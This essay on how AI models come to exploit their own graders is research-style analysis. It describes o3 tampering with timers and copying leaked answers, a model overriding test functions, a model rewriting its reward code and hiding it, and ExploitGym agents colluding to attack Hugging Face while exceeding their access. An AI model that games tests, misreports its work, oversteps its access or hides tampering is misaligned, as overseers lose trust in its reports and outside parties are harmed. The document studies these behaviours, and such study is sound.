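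Besides using the leaked answer, the submission tampered with the timer. A GPU runs in the background while the rest of the program continues, so a grader has to wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the clock. o3's code disabled the function that waits, so the kernel seemed to finish almost instantly. The grader had computed the right answer and compared it properly with the submission's output. But it ran the submission inside its own process, where the submission could inspect the grader's variables and replace the functions the grader relied on.

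o3 had written into the function's description that, when it couldn't find the grader's answer, it would restore the waiting function and run a real kernel. So a developer who tried the code elsewhere might have seen it do honest work. METR later asked o3 ten times whether its plan for this submission adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

Other submissions from o3 involved only tampering. One returned an object that compared as equal to anything the grader checked it against. Another replaced the evaluation function with one that always reported success. METR's table of results, which Daniel reproduced in a cross-post to the forum LessWrong, lists 6 exploits in 24 runs of one kernel-writing task and describes them as overwriting the timer or copying the grader's answer. METR points out that the model received no reward for any of this, because these were evaluations.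 It takes the behaviour as evidence that o3 had learned to cheat during training, which is plausible, but the evaluations could not show this directly.

The eigensolver case involved no tampering at all. Twinkle, in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, describes a submission to a public leaderboard in July 2026. Twinkle is an AI agent that works for the programmer Matt Suiche, and it wrote both the submission and the account. The task was to decompose symmetric matrices. Given a matrix $A$, the program had to return a matrix of eigenvectors $Q$ and a list of eigenvalues $L$ such that

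$$A = Q\,\mathrm{diag}(L)\,Q^{T}, \qquad Q^{T}Q = I.$$

The checker tested these identities and a third one in high precision, along with the order of the eigenvalues and the format of the output. Such a checker is difficult to fool with a wrong answer, and the submission didn't rely on one. The benchmark first ran each submission once, untimed, on copies of the test matrices to confirm that it worked, then timed it on the same matrices. Twinkle's program solved each matrix in the untimed run and stored the solution. In the timed run, it recognised the matrix from 256 sampled entries and returned the stored solution.

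The submission passed every numerical check, and the timer correctly reported 1.203 milliseconds, nearly six times faster than the second-placed entry. Twinkle's best solver without the stored answers took 29.9 milliseconds. The benchmark had checked that the answers were right, but not that the program had computed them during the timed run. It cleared one of the GPU's caches between runs, but this did not affect solutions stored in an ordinary Python variable. The questions had leaked, since the program saw the timed matrices before it was supposed to.

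This is one agent's account of its own submission, though it includes enough code to show that the method would work. This case also depends on intent more than the others do. Twinkle notes that storing answers would be a legitimate optimisation in a service that receives the same matrix repeatedly. It was an exploit here because the competition was for programs that solve each matrix afresh. The entry was no longer on the leaderboard by the time the account appeared.

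Some kernel exploits rely on flaws in the task rather than on a leak or tampering. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a Sakana team ran a newer system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times over PyTorch. The average fell to 1.49 when they left out the tasks with design flaws. One flawed task applied softmax, which turns a list of numbers into proportions adding up to 1, to a list with only one number. The result is always 1, so a kernel that wrote in the 1 directly ran 124 times faster than PyTorch. Its code still contained the long calculation meant to feed the softmax, but nothing used the result, so a compiler could delete it as dead code.

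That kernel gives the right output for every permitted input without reading or changing anything it shouldn't. The fault is in the task, which required much less work than its designers thought. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) found a cruder form of the same behaviour in tests of seven leading models, which often wrote kernels that relied on particular input values. Better isolation, which a later section covers, would not stop either shortcut.

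### Does the model have to notice the flaw?

o3 found the grader's answer by looking for it, which suggests that a flaw is dangerous only if the model can observe it. In fact a model can sometimes observe a leak without being able to use it, and training can reinforce the use of a flaw that no model has noticed.

Some leaks are harmless because the model can't observe them. Suppose the sorting grader stops comparing at the first wrong answer, so it takes slightly longer when more of the early answers are right. An observer with a precise stopwatch could learn something about the secret. A model without a clock receives the same observations and scores as it would if the grader always took the same time, so its updates are also the same. But this depends on the model and its tools. If the developers later add a tool that reports running times, the model can use the leak even if the grader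 hasn't changed.

Other flaws raise scores even though no model observes them. Stanford Scaling Intelligence lists several timing faults, including one in which the kernel's work runs on one CUDA stream (a queue of work for the GPU) and the timer measures another. Using several streams is an ordinary way to speed up a program, so a model might write such a kernel without any information about the timer. The timer would then measure a nearly empty queue and report a very short time.

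Suppose one attempt in 1,000 does this by accident, and the model makes eight attempts at each task. About 0.8% of these groups of eight will contain at least one such attempt. The accidental attempt will usually score above its group's average, so the update will make that way of writing kernels more likely, even though the model never saw the timing code and had no information about why the kernel scored well.

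Researchers saw this kind of blind exploitation in electronic circuits long before language models. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to connect ten transistors into an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm built each candidate in real hardware, scored its output and bred new candidates from the ones that scored best. The score rewarded a steady frequency near 25 kilohertz. It also rewarded strong output, even if the signal was only noise, because evolution never got started without that reward.

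In 10 of 20 runs, the algorithm produced a circuit that oscillated within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but the experimenters found that they did not oscillate stably. They seemed to be amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals stayed steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that used the measuring oscilloscope as part of their wiring and stopped working when he unplugged it. Other oscillators worked until somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

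The radio circuits had no representation of the score or of how to raise it, although they arguably did observe something, since they picked up a signal and Bird and Layzell describe the result as a new kind of sensor. The oscilloscope is an even clearer case, because the circuits used it only as an electrical path to zero volts. The oscilloscope was there to measure the circuits, so the path was a side effect of measurement, like the sorting grader's temporary file. The algorithm produced both results by keeping the candidates that scored well, without any information about oscilloscopes or radio waves.

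Sakana's system was somewhere between blind search and deliberate cheating. A kernel that bypassed the correctness check would count as correct, and if it also seemed fast, the system could show it to the language models as an example to improve on. Lange and colleagues don't report whether any of the models understood why such a kernel did well, but the exploit could have spread through the examples even if none did.

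Conversely, a model may be able to observe a leak but gain nothing from it. If the sorting grader leaves behind the answers to lists that it will never use again, a submission can read the file, but doing so won't help it. A model may still look for leaked answers. On a task with competitive programming problems, METR found that o3 often assumed the answers were available and wrote code to read them, although METR hadn't supplied any. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking because they looked like a habit from training, but said it isn't clear whether looking for answers that don't exist is cheating.

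However, developers should be careful about calling a leak useless. Suppose a grader stores only a hash of its hidden 20-bit answer, and the hash leaks. Although nobody can practically calculate the answer backwards from a good hash, a model that can run code can hash all 1,048,576 candidates and see which one matches. This takes a few seconds on an ordinary computer and uses no graded attempts.

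So exploitation doesn't require observation, but observation makes it much faster. If a policy produces an exploit with probability $p$ in each attempt, the exploit will appear on average once every $1/p$ attempts. The timing accident, with a $p$ of one in 1,000, would appear early in training. A function that searches the call stack for the grader's answer has many parts that must all be right, so a policy that knew nothing about the grader might never write it. A model that has read the grader's code, or can guess what such code usually looks like, may write the function on its first attempt.

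METR's results are consistent with this. METR found exploits in 39 of 128 o3 runs on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks where the model could see the entire scoring function, and in 8 of 1,087 runs on HCAST, a broader set of tasks. Exploits were about 41 times as common in RE-Bench (METR gives "more than 43×", apparently from rounded percentages). METR suggests that seeing the scoring function may have made it easier to bypass and also prompted the model to try. But it adds that the RE-Bench tasks were harder and that the model worked with different supporting software, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from seeing the code.

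Amodei and colleagues suggested using adversarial training to blind an agent to how its reward is generated. If this worked, it would remove o3's advantage. It would not have affected the evolved circuits, which had no knowledge of the scoring.

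## How a model comes to exploit its own grader

Self-exploitation occurs when a model in training gains reward through a flaw in its own grading, with no outside attacker. The evolved circuits did this through variation and selection alone, and reinforcement learning also varies behaviour and keeps whatever scores well.

The model first produces the exploit by chance, from prior knowledge of how test programs usually work, or by inspecting its surroundings, as o3 did. Once the exploit earns a high score, the training update makes it more likely, so the next batch of attempts contains more of it and those attempts earn reward too. The behaviour may also spread to tasks where it has never earned reward, because the model uses the same parameters for every task.

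### How quickly a rare exploit can take over

Suppose a model has two strategies for a task. Honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, so their average reward is 0.3. The exploit always succeeds, so its average reward is 1. At the start, the model uses the exploit in one attempt out of 1,000, which makes the odds 1 to 999. Assume that each update multiplies a strategy's weight by $e$ raised to its average reward and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The rescaling cancels out of the odds, so each update multiplies them by

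$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{0.3}} = e^{0.7} \approx 2.01.$$

The odds roughly double each time. They reach even when $e^{0.7n} = 999$, which gives $n = \ln(999)/0.7 \approx 9.9$ updates.

| Updates | Attempts using the exploit | Average reward | Attempts that solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.30 | 30% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 0.32 | 29% |
| 10 | 52% | 0.67 | 14% |
| 15 | 97% | 0.98 | 0.8% |

A developer who watched only the average reward would see it climb from 0.30 to 0.98 and might conclude that the model had nearly mastered the task.

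The speed depends on how much more reward the exploit gets than honest work. If honest attempts succeeded 90% of the time, it would take about 69 updates for the exploit to reach even odds. If they always succeeded, the odds would never change. If the task was impossible, so that honest attempts never succeeded, about 7 updates would be enough.

This calculation holds the model's honest skill fixed, but training usually improves that skill, which narrows the exploit's advantage. It also treats the policy as a list of strategies with separate weights, which a real policy isn't, and the number of updates depends on how far each one moves the policy. Most importantly, it assumes that every update takes the exploit into account, however rare the exploit is. A training algorithm can learn only from attempts the model has made, so the model must first produce the exploit.

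Rarity therefore matters much more in practice than in the formula. If the exploit started at one attempt in a million, the formula would give about 20 updates instead of 10. But with 256 attempts per update, the exploit would take about 3,900 updates on average to appear even once.

Even after an exploit appears, ordinary policy-gradient training strengthens it only as often as the model produces it. In the simplest version, with one adjustable number for each strategy, the average update raises the logarithm of the exploit's odds by $2p(1-p) \times 0.7$, where $p$ is the exploit's share of attempts. At $p = 0.001$ this is 0.0014, compared with 0.7 in the idealised case. With the same nominal step size, the exploit would take more than 700 updates to reach even odds, and it would make up less than 1% of attempts for about nine-tenths of that time. Developers could therefore see almost no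 exploitation for most of a training run and then a sudden rise.

### An experiment with one flaw

Researchers created this situation with Qwen 3 4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 992 programming puzzles from the website LeetCode. The grader called a function named `run_tests()`, which contained the test cases. If an answer defined its own `run_tests()`, that definition replaced the grader's. The prompt included the function's name but not the fact that the model could replace it.

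Before training, the model exploited this flaw, or tried to, in 0.09% of attempts, almost the same as the starting rate in the idealised case. Each update used 256 attempts, so at that rate such an attempt would turn up about once every four updates. The model learned the exploit within about 80 to 100 updates.

After 200 updates, the researchers tested the model on 113 new puzzles. In about 79% of its answers, the model passed only its own version of the tests. In another 14%, it solved the puzzle correctly but replaced the tests anyway. Models trained on the same puzzles without the flaw hacked in about 0% of cases, so ordinary programming practice doesn't explain the behaviour.

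This would happen even if the developers' test function were perfect, because the grader instead calls a function with the same name that the model wrote in its answer. This is clearly tampering, even though the model did nothing more than write that function.

The researchers tested whether the model hacked because it misunderstood the prompt and thought it was supposed to write the tests. They tried one prompt that explained how the function should report errors and another that made clear that defining the function would override the evaluation. The model learned to hack with both, but the hacking rate with the first was only about 21%, down from 79% with the original prompt, so ambiguity may account for some of the original hacking. The researchers ran each variation only once.

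An exploit can also grow without direct reward. In another variation, the researchers used the real tests to identify every successful hack and removed it from the updates, but the hacking rate still rose slowly to 0.9%. Correct answers that also replaced the tests stayed in the training data, and their number grew. Because the method gives every token in an answer the same credit, each of these answers probably reinforced replacing the tests as well as solving the puzzle.

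### When there are many flaws to find

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a much less successful attempt to produce the same behaviour. The non-profit research group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type had its own flawed grader, and a secure grader checked whether an answer really worked. The easiest exploit was to insert a particular phrase as a comment. In a harder one, the grader computed the expected outputs from the same inputs it passed to the submission, so the submission could swap those inputs for ones with known answers. The problem descriptions contained hints disguised as specifications, logs or error messages.

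EleutherAI tried many training set-ups, mainly on the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3. Unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits, the models learned to hack only very slowly or not at all. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure graders' scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Some of that gap came from honest answers with bugs that the flawed graders missed, so it overstated the amount of hacking.

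Both experiments used Qwen 3 models, so the model family can't explain the difference by itself. The number of different flaws probably matters more. Every LeetCode puzzle had the same flaw, so the model only had to learn to define one function, whose name was in the prompt, and each success reinforced its tendency to write the same few lines of code. EleutherAI's set had an average of about 29 problems for each type of exploit, and a trick that worked on one type would generally fail on the others, so a model had to learn to look for flaws to score well across the whole set.

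The next experiment supports this explanation. EleutherAI fine-tuned models, training them directly on 371 examples of 13 exploit types, and then tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited the grader in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally able to find new exploits, but GPT-OSS used them more readily. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen models don't easily carry a tendency to hack from one coding problem to another, which would explain their slow progress in reinforcement learning. This would also fit the LeetCode result, where the model only had to carry over the name of a function.

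Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) examined how far cheating could spread by training a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. In the first, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. Anthropic then gave the model access to a version of its own reward code, which it had never had in training. The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also hid what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful never tried this in 100,000 trials.

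Anthropic deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and gave it a hidden space for planning. Anthropic made no claim about how models of the time would behave in realistic conditions, but it showed for the first time that small forms of cheating could lead to reward tampering without direct training in tampering.

The 45 trials amount to 0.14%, and Anthropic called the behaviour extremely rare, but Qwen 3 4B started at an even lower rate, 0.09%. Anthropic measured how often an exploit appears on a new task and didn't then reward it there. The LeetCode researchers did reward the exploit, and its rate rose to 79%. The two results look very different mainly because they come from different points in the same process.

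### Comparing finished models

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 existing models exploit shortcuts, without training any of them. The models used files and software tools to complete tasks in data processing, log analysis, program optimisation and file recovery. In one task, a model had to build a five-step machine learning system. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script and saw that it required only a report with three numbers and a model file. It invented plausible numbers and submitted an empty model file.

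R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, 13.9% (95% confidence interval 10.0% to 18.5%). DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training, had a rate of 0.6% (0.1% to 2.6%). R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, whereas V3's relied mainly on example answers. The gap appeared in all four kinds of task.

This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploitation, but Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in their whole later training, not only in the use of reinforcement learning. The exact rates are also hard to reconcile with the sample sizes. The design gives each model ten six-step instances of each kind of task, plus a few longer chains of tasks, so a single exploit would put the rate for that kind above 1%. Yet the paper reports V3 rates between 0.4% and 0.8% for every kind.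 The exact rates therefore shouldn't be relied on, though the difference between the two models is large enough to take seriously.

The benchmark also had harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and the same opportunities to cheat. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models. R1-Zero's went from 13.9% to 22.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 went from zero to 1.8% and 1.2%. The last two increases are small enough that they could be chance, but the pattern across all the models is unlikely to be. In the idealised case, an exploit also becomes common faster when honest work succeeds less often, because training updates favour it. These finished models weren't learning from the benchmark, but they took shortcuts more often within a single attempt when the honest route was long.

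Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploit episodes included an explicit rationale, usually about saving effort or time. R1-Zero's stated rationale for inventing numbers was to produce a valid submission before time ran out.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent (a model that uses software tools) received a program with a known vulnerability and had to retrieve a secret string called the flag. Under the instructions, the agent could use only that vulnerability and would fail if it got the flag another way.

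OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Their account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

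Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs can't yield the flag through the intended vulnerability. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Agents were also more likely to join in when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer.

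Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Much of their joint effort went into deceiving this scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that this effort led the agents to attack Hugging Face in search of information about how the scorer worked.

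The agents wrongly believed that OpenAI's grader read their records. They could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated, so the real grader was much easier to exploit than the one they imagined. But a stricter grader would probably not have prevented the attack, because the agents already behaved as though they faced one.

OpenAI's own report attributes the attack to a simpler motive, finding solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. These figures are tentative because the investigators had no time to check the model's classifications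 carefully. Still, the interpretation by Wijk and colleagues fits the circumstances better than OpenAI's. The agents already had the flags, and many were convinced that no legitimate solution existed, so they still needed a way past the scorer.

The incident took place during an evaluation, so no training update reinforced the attack. But OpenAI reviewed the training of the research model behind most of the activity and found self-exploitation there. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way to reach the hidden library, copied it into its answer and received a positive reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface had no setting for this. The agent gave itself administrator access to the machine and changed the time, which also earned reward.

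Tasks with a missing tool or a broken connection are particularly likely to teach a model to exploit its grader. When every honest attempt fails, the model can learn only from a successful exploit. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks but acknowledges that it trains at too large a scale to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended.

Cheating and unauthorised probing of the surrounding systems became more common over the training runs that OpenAI reviewed. Reinforcement would produce this increase, but a model that was becoming more capable would also find more ways around its restrictions. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would need a comparison run in which exploits earned no reward, like the one in the LeetCode experiment.

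### Whether the model has to want the reward

The researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that want reward, though it is natural to describe the agents in these cases that way. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

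In Turner's main example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's routines for handling rubbish. The robot may later be able to predict that it would get a reward if it pressed the button. But its training has never strengthened a decision made for the sake of reward, so Turner sees no reason to expect it to press the button.

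Turner argues that training that selects for high reward need not produce agents that pursue it, just as evolution selected for reproductive success without producing creatures that have it as their overriding goal. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for whatever goes along with it, as in the game where the agent learned to go to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Some theorems guarantee a policy with the highest possible reward, but Turner points out that they rely on the algorithm considering every option, and no real-world agent can explore them all.

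Turner limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly without planning ahead. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, cites an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for many other algorithms. A program that chooses each move by searching for the highest predicted reward does pursue reward in a straightforward sense. Turner also wrote in 2022 that he had not analysed models that learn from text before reinforcement learning begins. Such models already have a concept of reward, so an update could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. He has since accepted this point, but still doubts that reinforcement learning alone will turn a model into a reward optimizer.

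Testing who is right is difficult because a model that pursues reward from its grader and one that pursues the intended objective behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers train a model on invented documents that lead it to believe the grader rewards something that conflicts with what users or developers want, then measure which of the two the model follows. Reading a model's reasoning is less reliable. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that, before its alignment training, reasoned at great length about what its testers wanted it to think they wanted, in such a convoluted way that the reasoning could support almost any interpretation.

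The LeetCode model took reward without solving the puzzle in about 79% of its answers, but only in one setting and by one method. That may not be enough to meet Turner's definition, even though the definition doesn't require an agent to have any internal representation of reward. To find out whether reward guided the model, the researchers could have told it that replacing the tests would no longer earn anything. It should then stop if it was pursuing reward, but might continue if it only had a habit. The 14% of answers that solved the puzzle and replaced the tests anyway suggest a habit, because a correct solution would have passed without the replacement, but a model that was unsure of its solution might also replace the tests as insurance.

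The Hugging Face agents constantly reasoned about their scorer, which looks much more like reward-seeking. But some of them risked or gave up their own chance of passing to collect information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do this unless it thought it had already failed, and several of these agents thought they had.

Exploitation can be reinforced regardless of this uncertainty. The update strengthens whatever preceded the reward, whether that was a plan to get reward, a habit of writing a certain function or an accident. Turner considers an agent that presses its reward button by chance early in training, and he doesn't dispute that the update would make it press the button again. He advises keeping the button away from the agent until the agent can predict what pressing it would do. This is hard to do when the agent writes code that runs alongside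 its grader. In the LeetCode experiment, the equivalent of the button was a function that the model could define in any answer, and the model had already begun to define it before training.

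## What a correct reward could mean

About 14% of the LeetCode model's answers solved the puzzle but also replaced the grader's tests, and those answers earned full reward. Whether that reward was correct depends on what the developers meant to score. The solutions worked and would have passed the real tests, but nobody wanted the model to replace the tests.

### Four definitions

Write $\tau$ for a trajectory, $\hat r(\tau)$ for the reward it receives, and $r^*(\tau)$ for the reward it deserves, meaning the score that the developers would give if they had seen everything that happened in the attempt. "The reward is correct" can then mean any of the following:

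- A: The code meets its functional specification. For every input that satisfies the precondition, it returns the specified score.
- B: Every attempt that occurred in training received the score it deserved, so $\hat r(\tau) = r^*(\tau)$ for every $\tau$ in the training record.
- C: Every trajectory the model could produce would receive the score it deserves, so the same equation holds for all of them, including those in which the model reads or alters the grader.
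- D: Reward goes only to good behaviour chosen for good reasons. A trajectory earns reward only if the developers would approve of both what the model did and why it did it.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives every state of the world a true reward and an observed reward, with a "corruption function" that turns the first into the second. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. A robot that has never stood in the shower can satisfy B, because all its rewards so far were correct, but it doesn't satisfy C, because it could still step into the shower.

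The definitions become more demanding from A to D, but a reward can meet a later one without meeting all the earlier ones. C implies B, since the attempts in training are among those the model could produce. B doesn't imply A, because grading code with a bug may have scored every attempt properly if no attempt triggered the bug. Even a grader that always returned 1 would satisfy B if every attempt deserved a 1. Under D, developers also judge the model's reasons, and they could apply this definition to the training record alone or to everything the model could do. A grader that never gave a reward would satisfy D, so in practice developers would also require good behaviour for good reasons to earn some reward.

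### Three attempts that score 1

| Definition | A submission copies the sorting answers from the temporary file | An honest submission sorts the lists and never opens the file | A model copies a correct answer from a hidden key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| B | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect |
| C | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| D | Incorrect | Depends on the model's reasons | Incorrect |

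B and C differ in the middle column. The honest submission deserved its 1, but the grader fails under C because another submission could have read the file. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this kind. The task was to work out which telecom records referred to the same entity, and the hidden labels were in a public repository. One agent built a matching procedure from the files it was given, while another downloaded the labels and copied its groupings from them. Both got the same reward. The paper therefore gives separate verdicts on whether a task exposes a shortcut and whether a run uses one.

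The last column is harder to judge than the first, as the copied groupings show. A sorting routine that needs the answer file is a bad one, but a correct grouping is just as useful when it has been copied. If the developers only wanted the groupings, they might say that the copy deserved its reward. The table is for the case where they wanted the model to learn the task and therefore judge the whole attempt.

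To apply A, a developer needs only the specification and the code. B requires a record of what happened in each attempt, because a copied answer and an honest one can be identical. The model's transcript may not be enough, since it leaves out much of what happens on the machine. On attempts that people had already judged, Zheng and colleagues told exposure from use with 96% accuracy when they had evidence from the surrounding infrastructure, while a detector that read only transcripts was 36% accurate.

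Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, applied something close to B to 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. Language models judged whether each pass was legitimate or "unearned". An unearned pass counted as a violation only if there was also evidence of an exploit, of intent, and of relevance to the grade, none of which B requires. In one unearned pass, an agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file, although the scoring rubric required an existing one. The agent showed no sign of deliberate cheating, but its score was still wrong by the task's own standard.

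People can disagree about what an attempt deserves even when they have the full record. Two members of the team independently labelled whether 39 of the passes were legitimate and agreed on 34 (87%). But their kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25, which implies that they would have agreed about 83% of the time by chance. The same person was stricter in every disagreement.

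B can also hold for a grader with one model and fail with the next. On SWE-bench Pro, Luo and colleagues found violations in 2 of 104 tasks with GPT-5.1, in 71 of 104 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and in none of 96 with GPT-6 Astra. They caution that they didn't standardise access to commit histories or the internet, so changed settings may explain part of the fall. These were evaluations rather than training runs, but in training too, developers couldn't tell from a clean record whether the flaw had gone or the model had merely stopped using it.

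Developers can automate some of the inspection that B requires. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) uses environments where the designers have planted flaws, such as a hidden solution file, so that a program can flag any attempt that exploits one. This check is reliable for the planted flaws but doesn't cover flaws that the designers missed.

C requires knowledge of every route by which the model could reach the grader or its secrets. On one task, Luo and colleagues blocked access to a protected commit and confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere on the machine, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. After they removed the copy, no agent reached the protected content in any new attempt. They limit that claim to the agents and the number of attempts they tested, so it only checks B on new attempts.

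D requires evidence about why the model acted as it did. Graders that check a model's working provide some of that evidence. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports that 66 of 996 correct mathematical answers scored 3 or lower for process, on a rubric that gave up to 7 points for covering the standard steps. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, although a valid but unusual solution could also miss standard steps. The grading prompt in *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for checking reasoning in mathematics and engineering, treats the process as correct if the answer comes with no working, so an answer copied from a key could pass.

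Even complete working can be misleading. In one violation that Luo and colleagues found, the user had disclosed the first six characters of the right answer to the agent. The agent presented what looked like a derivation, but it had invented a constant to make the calculation produce those characters.

### Shah's two pull-request scenarios

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave more than ten full-time alignment researchers a short quiz about two imaginary failures. In the first, a model learns to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Human programmers merge the useful ones, and each merge earns the model reward. The programmers judge correctly throughout training. After deployment, the model builds "human farms" where people must merge pull requests that add useless print statements all day.

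The second scenario is the same, except that the model noticed during training that it was being trained, and wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers into thinking it was helpful. It was already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Shah asked whether each failure was outer or inner misalignment. Outer misalignment roughly means that the reward function doesn't capture what the developers want, and inner misalignment means that the model learns to pursue something other than what the reward function captures. A majority called the first scenario outer misalignment, and almost everyone called the second inner. But the second scenario only adds information to the first, so if the second is clearly inner misalignment, the first can only be inner or ambiguous.

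B holds in both scenarios, because Shah stipulates that the programmers never made a mistake during training. D fails in the second scenario, because the model earned reward for useful work it did in order to deceive. In the first scenario, we don't know the model's reasons, so we can't tell whether D holds.

C remains unclear even in the second scenario, where we know what happened and why. If the reward was for how well a pull request implemented the requested feature, as judged by a programmer, then a useless print statement would earn nothing, and the model had learned the wrong goal. If the reward was for getting a programmer to merge the request, then every merge on the farm would earn full reward, and the reward function was wrong from the start. Both descriptions fit the training record equally well. Shah argues that we must choose a counterfactual before we can say what the reward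 "would have been" in a situation that never arose.

He thinks the choice is easier when a program defines the reward in a simple environment. Shah and colleagues tested an existing agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, although the program gave it one negative reward after another. The same program calculated the reward in the new situation, so no one had to guess it. When they say this agent received correct feedback during training, they mean "correct" in the sense of B.

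### The reward for a tampered attempt

The sorting grader is also a program, but it doesn't avoid the problem with the merge button, because running it gives a clear answer only if the model doesn't interfere with it. One version of the grader saves its answers to a file in a shared directory and returns 1 if that file is missing. With this version, "the reward" for a submission could mean the score the grader delivers, the score it would have returned if the submission hadn't interfered, or the score the developers would have given.

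| Submission | Grader as it ran | Grader without interference | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts every list | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prints nothing and deletes the answer file | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the answers from the file | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sorts every list and deletes the file | 1 | 1 | Undecided |

If C refers to what the developers would have said, it can never fail, because the deserved reward is defined as the score the developers would give. C would only compare that score with itself, so every grader would be correct, even one that a model had completely overwritten.

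The score without interference is a more useful comparison. In their later work on tampering, Everitt and colleagues start from the conditions that a user assumes will hold, such as the agent leaving the reward code alone. The user hopes that the program's reward will match the intended one when these conditions hold, and an agent tampers if it influences the program by breaking one of them. Developers could therefore ask what the grader would have returned if the conditions had held. This gives the right score for the submission that deletes the file, but it doesn't help with the copied answers, because reading the file doesn't change the grader.

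The developers might add a condition that no submission can read the file. But the copying attempt couldn't have taken place if the file had been unreadable, so the developers would have to guess what the submission would have done instead, which requires another counterfactual.

If C is to rule out both tampering and leaks, it has to compare what the developers would say with the delivered reward, the number that would actually reach the update. C then becomes a claim about the whole machine, including the shared directory, and this grader doesn't satisfy it. This definition still doesn't settle what reward is correct for the submission in the last row of the table, which does the task and interferes with the grader, like the LeetCode answers that solved the puzzle and replaced the tests. The developers have to decide what that submission deserves, because no fact about the grader can determine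 that.

### Rewards that nobody ever gave

One reader replied to Shah that developers can often find out what reward they would have given, by running the reward function or asking the people who label the data. The reader's main objection was that such a reward can't have affected the finished model, so it makes no sense to classify the model's failures by it. Shah agreed that this was another good reason to be sceptical of classifying failures that way.

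As a condition on training, C reduces to B. Suppose two runs make all the same random choices, but only one has the answer file in its temporary directory. If no submission opens the file, every attempt gets the same score in both runs, so every update is the same and the finished models are identical. Explaining how the model turned out therefore requires knowing whether B held, but not whether C did.

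Before a run, though, developers don't know which attempts will occur. The LeetCode model made 51,200 attempts during training. If an exploit has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each attempt, there is about a 95% chance that it never appears in a run of that size. Over 20 such runs, that chance falls to about 36%. A grader that satisfies C would guarantee B whichever attempts occur.

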